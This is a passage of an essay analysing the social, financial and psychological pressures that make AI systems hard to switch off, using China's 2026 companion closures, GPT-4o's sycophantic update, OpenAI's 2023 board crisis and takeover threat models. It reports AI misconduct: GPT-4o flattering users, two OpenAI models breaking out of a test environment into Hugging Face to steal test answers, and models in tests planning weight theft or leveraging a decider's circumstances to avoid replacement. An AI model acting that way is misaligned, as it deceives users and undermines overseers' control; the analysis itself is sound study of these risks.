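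They also had a financial reason. Chatting with characters used a lot of computing and brought in little money, because the apps had been largely free until shortly before. NDTV Profit reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, described companions as high in risk and low in returns. Zhou was an outsider commenting on his rivals, but MiniMax's behaviour supports his view. MiniMax, whose app Xingye is built for this kind of companionship, told 刘 and colleagues that it had a plan for complying and expected no major change to its business. So at least a company that depended on such a service could keep it going.

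ByteDance also kept a companion business, sending Doubao's users to its separate app, Maoxiang. A lawyer quoted by 刘 and colleagues called this kind of separation the cleanest solution, because an assistant and a companion would otherwise share one system of controls but be subject to two sets of rules.

In the threshold model, ByteDance and Alibaba acted like companies that count only their own losses. They had little to lose from a closure, so a very small chance of harm was enough to justify one to them, however much adults loved the characters. The rules probably pushed the companies' threshold further below a neutral decider's, because they held companies responsible for harm to users but set no comparable penalty for taking away something users valued.

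### Grief, complaints and workarounds

Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged 280,000 messages with an AI boyfriend on Doubao in a little over a year. She told Bloomberg that the closure notice was like learning the date of a lover's death and that she had felt unable to go on living. Li Linlin, 24, told the Associated Press that the closure was like parents forcing a couple apart.

Some users lost simulations of people who had died. In 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026), Luo Mengmeng describes recreating her grandfather, who had died of lung cancer, and paying someone to copy his voice from old recordings. On the night of the closure, she waited until midnight and sent the message "Grandpa". A red exclamation mark appeared, with a note that the character was now private. Another woman had told a simulation of her father, who was killed in a road accident in 2015, that she had married,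 bought a home and had a child.

The authorities dropped the draft's ban on imitating the relatives of older users. The companies' shortcut removed simulated relatives for users of every age.

The attachment did not always help people. One woman, surnamed Chen, built a character from an ex-boyfriend's personality and voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that it made her cling to the past and that she came to value it above her memories of the man (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). When it disappeared, she joined a group that campaigned for users' rights and said she would gladly pay to have it back. Just Security reported that some parents were relieved.

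Users complained in large numbers. According to ABC News, some deleted the apps in protest, and others ran a social media campaign urging people to phone the authorities and the companies. Many suspected that the government wanted women to give up virtual boyfriends and have babies, though the reports offer no evidence for this. Ten days after the rules took effect, The Information found users still discussing how to pressure the companies into restoring the companions.

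It didn't work. In mid-October the feature was still closed, and Doubao was about to clear the old conversations, as it had announced. GPT-4o's users did much better in August 2025, when OpenAI brought the model back within days.

Doubao had let people read their old chats until 15 October. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that Qwen users lost their conversations as soon as the service closed. Saving chats was slow even on Doubao because it had no button to export everything. A user with tens of thousands of messages had to scroll through and select them or take screenshots.

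Article 16 requires providers to let people copy their chat history, contrary to The Next Web's claim that the rules give users no right to take their data out. But it doesn't require a format that another app could use to rebuild the character, which is what many users wanted.

Users still tried to recreate their characters by feeding old chats into other apps or by rebuilding them on Maoxiang from a description. The copies had different voices, ways of speaking and memories, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), because a character depends on the underlying model and the app's memory and safety settings as well as its written profile. One person who tried Maoxiang ran out of free use after 15 or 20 minutes and then had to wait, watch an advertisement or pay 25 yuan a month. Another user, Evangeline Qi, 24, who was extracting her AI boyfriend's memories with a friend's help, told Bloomberg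 that you can't break up with someone because he has forgotten a few things.

### What the closure cost and what it achieved

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost a companion. ByteDance said in 2024 that users had created more than 8 million characters, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users. The company has not updated that count, though Doubao had 382 million monthly users by May 2026. If 1% of them had a companion, a share made up for illustration, that would be 3.8 million people, about as many as used Maoxiang in June.

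Mass attachment stopped neither the Chinese government nor the companies. But the case is a weaker test of a state's resolve than it appears. The government did not ban companions for adults, so officials could leave the unpopular part to the companies. Attached adults also had alternatives, though worse ones, which may have weakened the protest. And Chinese officials don't face competitive elections; a government that does might have found the same complaints harder to ignore.

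The benefits are even less certain than the costs. A 16-year-old in Henan province told Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, that he stopped using companions when Doubao closed its characters. But a ninth-grade student in the same article was still using an app in adult mode, where she could easily send more than 1,000 messages in one sitting. According to Just Security, whether Maoxiang's restrictions for minors applied could depend on the age a user gave, and children can register elsewhere with an adult's identity number. Sixth Tone reports that other apps began to demand identity documents after Doubao's users arrived. It is unknown how many minors stopped using companions and how many moved to an app with weaker safeguards.

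Research on AI companions doesn't settle whether users are better off without them. 爱范儿 describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those who used it intensively and mainly for company had lower well-being, especially if they had few friends. But a survey of 612 users in mainland China, summarised by The Next Web, found that more attached users were less lonely and felt better. Both studies only observed people who had chosen to use the apps, so the results may reflect lonely people seeking out companions and satisfied users keeping them, rather than any effect of the apps.

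The closure was a chance to learn more because millions of people may have lost the same kind of product within the same two weeks, for reasons unrelated to how each of them was doing. Researchers could have surveyed these users before and after the closure and compared them with Xingye's users, who kept access to theirs. No such study appears to have been published. The companies' safety assessments must cover hours of use and users' ages, but the rules don't require anyone to publish them, and Just Security notes that the assessments don't measure emotional dependence as a separate category.

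Chen Yu, a doctoral student who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that instead of outright bans she would prefer better regulation of the platforms, with ways for users to mourn, save memories and move their characters. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should support people who turn to AI for comfort. Both proposals would have allowed the rules for minors while reducing the loss to adults, which those rules did not require.

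### Broad concern and small, determined groups

American opinion polls show wide unease about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. The article also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

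Few systems have gone offline because people think AI is progressing too fast. One reason is that polls about the pace of AI aren't about a particular system. A person who thinks progress is too fast may use a chatbot every day and not want to lose it, and no company can satisfy that person by withdrawing one product. The angry crowds of 2016 to 2026 had a specific target that a company or ministry could remove, and they could easily tell whether they had won.

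The other reason is that deciders respond to what people do. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose that 100 million people are mildly worried about AI and one in 10,000 complains to a company. AI companies then receive 10,000 complaints between them. If 500,000 people are attached to one model and one in 20 complains, its maker alone receives 25,000. This invented example shows how a group 200 times smaller can produce a larger S for the company deciding whether to switch the model off.

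Answering a poll also requires no commitment. People who would vote on the issue and people who will soon forget it can both answer "somewhat concerned", and counting them together makes the public look more determined than it is.

The groups that won could hurt whoever made the decision, and their demands were fairly easy to meet. GPT-4o's users in 2025 could cancel subscriptions, and OpenAI could restore the model in days. England's students had parents who voted, and a replacement grade already existed. Bereaved American parents could sue. Doubao's users in China also felt strongly, but most had paid nothing, so ByteDance lost little by angering them, and giving in would have exposed it to a regulator that could stop the service.

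A handful of cases can't prove this pattern, and small groups that lose tend to leave less of a record. The forced pause of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 does fit the pattern. A few technology leaders with access to senior officials reportedly pressed the US government beforehand, although a majority of the public might well have agreed with them.

Broad public concern may matter more once officials want to act. If most voters think AI is moving too fast, a minister who orders a pause has less to fear from them. But users attached to the paused system would object loudly, and the worried majority might not publicly defend the order.

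## How do colleagues, careers and revenue affect the people who run AI systems?

Within a company, the person who decides whether to stop an AI system often has to keep working with the colleagues affected by that decision. An engineer who holds back a launch may undo months of other people's work because of evidence that could turn out to mean nothing. Outsiders rarely see these decisions, so most of what they know comes from company statements, court testimony and private messages released in lawsuits.

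### Five pressures against stopping

People fear false alarms, or stops that turn out to be unnecessary, because everyone can see the losses they caused but not the accidents that justified stops prevented. In *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012) studied Australian hospitals where ward staff could call an emergency team to a patient who was getting worse. Staff failed to respond properly to 42% of the unstable patients, although most staff knew that the patient met the criteria for a call. In interviews, they gave mainly social and cultural reasons. A lack of information was clearly not the main problem, but the study doesn't separate fear of a needless call from deference to senior doctors.

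Stopping a system also feels more like an act than letting it run does. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) found that many people would refuse a hypothetical vaccine for a child even if it would kill fewer children than the disease.

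Pilots face a similar choice when an aircraft coming in to land is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable close to the ground. Airlines tell them to climb away and try again, but the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews do so in only about 3% of such cases. Omission bias may not be the only reason, since most unstable approaches end in a safe landing and pilots learn from that too. Like an aircraft on its approach, a model that already serves customers carries on unless somebody intervenes. An unreleased model should be different, because releasing it takes a decision to act, but once a company has set a launch date, holding the model back starts to feel like the action.

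Conformity is changing what you say or do to match the people around you. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) tested how it affects raising an alarm. They let smoke into a room where volunteers were filling in forms. Of the volunteers who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In an office where everyone is worried but looks calm, each person may take the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

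Loyalty to a project can make people defend it after it starts to go badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had business students divide money between parts of an imaginary company. Students who had chosen a division themselves gave it more money after it failed than students who had inherited someone else's choice. The engineers who know a model best are usually the ones who built it, so a company that relies on their judgement is relying on people who are loyal to the model.

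A company also loses revenue when it switches a product off. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that workplace injury rates were higher at firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms that only just reached their forecasts had also raised workloads and cut discretionary spending. This is a correlation, but it suggests that managers who are slightly short of a target sometimes reach it in ways that make work less safe.

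Revenue is a poor measure of V, the value lost in a switch-off. If a company withdraws a chatbot and its customers move to a rival that is nearly as good, V is small, but the company loses all their fees. In the threshold model, those fees belong in S. The narrow accounting that made ByteDance and Alibaba quick to close their AI characters would make a company reluctant to close a product that earned a lot.

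Senior staff may also own part of the company. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed a stake worth about $30 billion. A switch-off that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost him about $300 million on paper. Few people who oversee hazardous equipment have such a large financial interest in keeping it running, though there is no public evidence that Brockman's stake has influenced his decisions.

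### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering and too quick to agree with people, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the decision to launch, which the first leaves out.

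The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's replies on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and the company believes that this measure, together with other changes, weakened the main measure's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

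Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the fault, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it.

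OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because users liked it. OpenAI later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI had trained the model partly to win thumbs-up ratings from users, and then took users' ratings as a sign that the model was ready. Users were likely to rate a flattering model highly, so their ratings were badly suited to catching flattery that the training had introduced.

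Such a test can be misleading. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one update in five is too flattering, and that a flattering update has an 80% chance of pleasing users in the A/B test while a sound one has a 60% chance. A good result then raises the chance that the update is too flattering from 20% to 25%, so it is weak evidence *for* the fault. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease would raise the chance from 25% to 50%. On these numbers, the testers' unease, which OpenAI set aside, was more informative than the A/B test it relied on.

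OpenAI's second account shows why it overruled the testers' hunch. The alternative, it says, was to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Someone who feared a false alarm and would have to justify the delay would see the choice that way. The testers had no graph showing the problem and no name for it. OpenAI doesn't discuss revenue or careers in either account, so we can't tell from them whether these also mattered.

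Reversing the decision was easier. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A working replacement was ready, and the people complaining wanted the update gone, whereas people protested when the company later retired GPT-4o itself.

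OpenAI said that from then on, problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. If it keeps to this, it will no longer overrule testers who have a bad feeling about a model just because users like it.

### The 2023 board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed the decision within five days under pressure from staff and investors. OpenAI had given control of the company to this non-profit board so that its mission would come before investors' profits. The dismissal did not concern an AI system, but the same directors would have had to step in if the company had refused to stop a dangerous one.

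The board removed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At a trial in 2026, the former director Helen Toner testified that the board removed him because of a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, confirmed at the same trial that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

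Brockman resigned in protest, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire Altman. Fortune (2023) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement to bring him back.

Altman contributed to the pressure. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces his texts with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had made interim chief executive. On the evening of 19 November she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Around midnight he suggested that she and her colleagues organise a petition in which everyone said they would quit and join his planned new venture. The letter came out the next day. It may not have been his idea, because he had asked earlier that evening whether the team should send one, which suggests that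 staff had already discussed it.

Murati had told OpenAI's board about problems with Altman's management, but she was the first to sign the letter for his return, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever signed too. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reports that he said he deeply regretted his role in removing Altman and threatened to quit unless the board, which he was still on, resigned.

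The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that Sutskever changed his mind after talking with employees and with Brockman's wife, Anna, who cried and pleaded with him at the office. Sutskever had reportedly officiated at the Brockmans' wedding in 2019, and Brockman had just left the company over a decision Sutskever had helped to make.

Under oath in May 2026, he explained the reversal differently. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, according to Observer, and he called signing a "Hail Mary". The two explanations could both be true, because people can be moved by a friend's distress and also have a good argument for doing what the friend wants. They are likely to remember the argument better than the distress.

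If most of OpenAI's staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work outside the board's control. A director who cared only about safe development might have concluded that dismissing Altman would no longer achieve anything. The threat to resign therefore changed what the directors' decision would accomplish, as well as making them unpopular. A board that wanted to stop a system could face the same threat from the people who know how to rebuild it elsewhere.

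The number of signatures is weaker evidence that the board was wrong because employees may have had other reasons to sign. As the letter spread, people who refused to sign stood out, and Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Staff also had money at stake. The Information reported that his removal endangered a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Others may have trusted him, or resented losing him without a proper explanation.

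The board was partly responsible for this pressure. Sutskever later acknowledged that the process had seemed rushed, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that nobody had given him a clear reason for the dismissal. But Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Better preparation might have won over some employees, but they would still have had a financial interest in his return.

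### When staff press for caution

Employees have also organised to restrain their employers. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke publicly about serious risks. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies later urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of their systems. The Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its systems be used for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

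The largest such effort is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules needed to control how fast automated AI research advances. They did not ask any company to pause or slow down now.

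The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Sutskever, who now runs his own company. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by early August. This count is more reliable than that of an ordinary online petition because, as Wu notes, people had to verify that they worked at a frontier company.

The letter followed a serious security incident. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

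OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. Google's official account posted nothing about it at first, though a senior DeepMind executive had signed. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected the same day, saying that talk of AI doom and centralised control was more dangerous, which put him at odds with Meta's chief scientist. Other critics suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules through regulation after losing ground to competitors.

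The signatories mainly argue that no company can slow down alone without losing out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this with an idea from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each company then gains more by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). So both race and gain 1 each, when they could have gained 3 each by slowing down. An engineer who persuaded just one company to slow down would only reduce its gain from 1 to 0, which is why the signatories want a mechanism that applies to everyone.

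This reasoning is about the pace of a whole industry, so it is a much weaker excuse for leaving a particular faulty system on. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. The volunteers in the smoky room lacked this. A public list of colleagues who share a worry could make it easier to voice that worry at work.

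Careful drafting also helped the letter attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act, because the letter only concerns preparing to act. Because the request is so modest, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

They are even weaker evidence of how many would risk their jobs for one. Anthropic's staff were agreeing with their chief executive, and conformity at that company may have favoured signing. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names. Some may have feared for their careers, but others probably wanted to keep their names off the internet. The 2026 signatories made no threat, unlike the staff who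 wanted Altman back in 2023, who had threatened to leave.

### Do companies explain warning signs away?

*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that company leaders will keep finding reasons not to switch their models off. The models earn money, and it is hard to get a company to give up income. When tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, companies kept the models online because they decided that the models were too incompetent to succeed, or had behaved that way only because the tests were contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that as long as companies react like this, only the models' limited abilities prevent an escape.

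Each warning sign is ambiguous and may have an innocent explanation, whereas the losses from stopping are certain. The people who judge the explanation also benefit from accepting it, so they could end up far too confident even if they are sincere every time.

Dismissing each warning sign because it is weak can be a mistake when there are several. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and each warning sign is twice as likely to appear if the system is dangerous. One sign raises the chance only to about 2%, and a manager could reasonably carry on. But five independent signs multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 24%, while a manager who dismissed each one would still estimate it at 1%.

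The best reply is that the signs may not be independent. If five tests share an artificial set-up that caused the behaviour, together they provide hardly more evidence than one test, and the chance of danger stays near 2%. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a company that withdrew a model after every alarming result would withdraw many harmless ones and discourage its staff from looking for problems. A company that calls a test contrived may be right or may be making an excuse. It could show which by repeating the test under realistic conditions and saying beforehand what result would make it withdraw the model.

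Companies have also stopped systems in response to warnings. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. But it described the prototype as an internal model it had never meant to release, so switching it off cost no sales. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product, and Nolan reports no similar step for it. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. By 29 July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident had reached that level.

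OpenAI's decision to withdraw the flattering update doesn't refute the argument either, since ChatGPT stayed available with the earlier version. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5 from the general public is harder for the pessimists to explain, because the company gave up possible sales of its strongest model, though it could still sell Fable 5. None of these companies had to give up a large existing income with nothing to replace it. Anthropic came closer to doing so with the pause of June 2026, but it was complying with a government order.

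## Could affection and public support make a dangerous AI hard to stop?

Users have already delayed a company's withdrawal of a model by six months. That model was GPT-4o, and the people it was said to harm were some of its own users. A larger worry is that the same kind of pressure could one day protect a system that endangers everyone. People who study risks from advanced AI were making this argument by 2023, and it has five steps:

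1. People grow attached to an AI system or come to depend on it.
2. This raises the social cost of stopping it.
3. The cost rises as more people use the system for longer.
4. The danger becomes clear only after the cost has risen.
5. The decider therefore leaves the system on when a neutral decider would switch it off.

Each of the five steps needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, but they also warn that evidence for one step of a path to catastrophe does not support the whole path. As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of holding when the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%.

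### What makes a system hard to switch off

Some obstacles to switching a system off have nothing to do with feelings. A system might gain power faster than people can react, or give no sign of danger until it is too late. It might run on so many machines that no single failure stops it, copy itself to new ones, or defend itself with cyberattacks or propaganda.

Dependence is an obstacle that people create themselves. Closing a bank that is "too big to fail" would damage other things that people value. That is a good reason to hesitate, but it also gives the people who value those things a motive to fight the closure. In the threshold model, the damage belongs in V, the value lost in a switch-off, and the fight adds to S, the social cost. In the 2023 version of the argument, emotional dependence carried about as much weight as economic dependence, and letting people see AI systems as pets,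 friends or partners counted as a large risk.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could permanently lose control of their future without any one AI system causing it. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, they expect institutions to have less reason to serve humans. Companionship is another such role. A machine can supply unlimited affection and patience, which few people can get from other humans, and societies have had little time to learn the risks.

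Kulveit and colleagues also expect limits on AI to be hard to maintain, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. This supports the idea that people would give up more by stopping AI as they use it more. But competition matters most in their account, and affection matters less. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that don't. There may also never be a moment when someone discovers a danger and has to decide whether to switch a system off.

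*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, including chip smuggling, the release of dangerous models, and "societal dependence and public support". People may support AI because it does dangerous work, helps to cure diseases or keeps them company, or just because companies promise these benefits. Barnett rates this problem as difficult to reverse, and five of the others as "almost impossible". Public dependence can also make AI companies' political influence more harmful, and that influence can in turn make the dependence worse.

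However, Barnett's plan for restraint would ban very large training runs and let people keep using existing systems that were not catastrophically dangerous. Someone who loved a chatbot would lose only future improvements, so affection for today's chatbots is a weak obstacle to the plan. Affection matters much more if the dangerous system is already in use. Barnett argues that containing it might be too difficult by then anyway, because a model that took a huge number of chips to train can run on a small number, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

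### How the bond grows

Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, argues that people first use an AI system for practical purposes and grow close to it later. Kim surveyed 301 US adults and followed 234 university students in Singapore over time. Among the students, habitual use predicted growing attachment, and the attachment grew faster in those who saw the system as more human. The US survey is weaker evidence because Kim questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the use or the attachment came first. Even in the Singapore study, something else, such as loneliness, could have caused both the habit and the attachment.

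If Kim is right, a tool that people adopt for work can become a companion to some of them without anyone planning it. This seems to have happened with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces an August 2025 post in which Sam Altman wrote that attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking this for about a year.

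OpenAI therefore knew about the attachment when it first removed the model. Social pressure that decision-makers can foresee may not stop them from switching a system off, though it can lead them to quickly reverse the decision.

Withdrawing a model doesn't always keep getting harder. OpenAI made GPT-4o harder to choose, then withdrew it a second time and did not bring it back. A company can reduce users' attachment before it withdraws a model, but this took OpenAI months, and a company might not have that long if a system turned out to be dangerous. Models also tend to stay in use for only a short time, which limits how long people have to form new bonds. This limit would disappear if people grew attached to a character that kept its name and manner while the company changed the model underneath.

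### Does attachment shorten the time for intervention?

Naito (2025) claims in *The GPT-4o Shock* that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still control a system. Naito collected 150 public posts about GPT-4o, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English, from 8 and 9 August 2025, just after OpenAI withdrew it. Over 90% of the posts came from X.

Naito sorted the posts into six categories, and a language model sorted them separately. A post counted as showing attachment if it described GPT-4o as something like a person, such as a trusted partner, or reacted emotionally to the loss of its personality. Attachment appeared in 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%). The odds of showing attachment were 5.9 times as high for Japanese posts as for English ones (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1).

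A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not hold for Japanese and English speakers in general, because Naito's search found people already posting about GPT-4o, mostly on one website. Ambiguous posts went into whichever category was more emotional. Almost a third of the English posts could not be classified, often because they were jokes or memes, and some of these may have come from upset people. Naito suggests that Japanese users are more likely to define themselves through their relationships, but did not test this.

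The sorting was also less reliable than reported. The paper gives an agreement score of 0.82 after correcting for chance, but Naito and the language model disagreed about 27 of the 150 posts, so 82% is their agreement before any correction. If both used each category about as often as it appears in the final results, the corrected score would be about 0.70. That is still reasonable agreement, and the difference between the languages would probably remain.

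The bigger problem is that all the posts in Naito's study come from two days, so they can't show attachment growing or opportunities to intervene disappearing. The data include no decision by a company or regulator, and Naito did not compare how willing attached and unattached users were to accept the change. On the first of the two days, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back, so some of the posts may have been written after the protest had succeeded.

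Naito also compares GPT-4o's withdrawal with three other changes to AI systems and finds the most grief where attachment was high. But there are only four cases, and Naito both chose them and rated the attachment in each. The study is good evidence that many people expressed attachment when they lost GPT-4o, but it provides hardly any evidence about how long a company has to act.

Six months passed before OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o, which gives a rough idea of how long attachment could delay a shutdown, though it may not have been the only cause. Such a delay does limited damage if the system is a flattering chatbot, but it could be disastrous if the system is copying itself to other computers.

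### When the danger shows late

Developers can't always tell before release what a model will do, because they don't fully understand how it works and can test it in only some of the situations where it will be used. GPT-4o is again the nearest real example of a system whose problems became clearer after people had grown attached to it.

In 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, and who hoped GPT-4o would die soon, called it "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning roughly that it did not reliably act in people's interests. The commentary *AI Craziness* quotes this remark and a later, more hesitant one. In the later remark, Roon said many very depressed people had written to say that talking to GPT-4o was keeping them from something worse. Roon thought that this was probably good unless it replaced something better in the long term, but that it was basically impossible to judge from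 a distance.

The messages contained information as well as feelings, though an outsider could think the critic was giving in to users' feelings. If GPT-4o was keeping some people alive, V was much larger than a critic might have assumed. But people who are attached to a system may not be able to tell whether it is helping them, and people it has badly harmed may not be able to write at all.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o, especially around misuse. Their findings support Roon's general judgement but don't show that the model was dangerous enough to withdraw at once. The researchers worked for a competitor and had turned off some of the safeguards, and misuse is a different problem from harm to lonely users.

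*AI Craziness* suggests another reason to worry, which is that people loved GPT-4o for the same traits that made it unsafe. A model that always takes the user's side is pleasant to talk to, but it gives bad advice to someone with a delusion. If this holds for other models too, the most loved systems will tend to be more harmful than average, at least to vulnerable users. The pattern may not necessarily extend to dangers such as cyberattacks, because a system can be good at hacking without being pleasant to talk to.

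A system might also take advantage of people's feelings deliberately. In simulated tests, models have used a decider's personal circumstances to avoid being replaced.

### How large would the distortion be?

In the threshold model, a warning that comes late could fail to get a system switched off. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the possible harm H is 100. In the system's first month few people use it, so V and S are both 0.5. A neutral decider switches it off at a 0.5% chance of harm, and a decider under pressure at 1%. Two years later V is 4 and S is 12, so the neutral decider's threshold is 4% and the other's is 16%. Researchers now find a 10% chance of harm. Either decider would have switched the system off at that risk in the first month, but now only the neutral one does.

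Part of the increase is not distortion. The neutral threshold rose from 0.5% to 4% because more people would lose something real.

The same arithmetic counts against the argument if the possible harm is enormous. If H is 1,000,000, the two thresholds after two years are 0.0004% and 0.0016%. A decider who believed there was even a 1% chance of catastrophe would switch the system off however many people loved it, so affection could protect such a system only if something else had also gone wrong.

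The decider may count only part of the harm. A company can't lose more than everything it has, even if the damage to other people is far greater. If it counts only 100 of the million units of harm, its threshold goes back up to 16%.

Alternatively, the person deciding may not believe the warning. Users who are attached to a system have a motive to doubt evidence against it, and early evidence of a new kind of danger will usually be easy to doubt. If millions of them tell a minister that the experts are exaggerating, the minister may come to believe the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. Affection would then influence the decision mainly by lowering the minister's estimate of p, the chance of harm, and very little through fear of angry voters.

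### Dependence without love

Practical dependence can make a system hard to remove even if people feel no affection for it. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Its model Claude turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. By February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over limits on military use, and a senior official said Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

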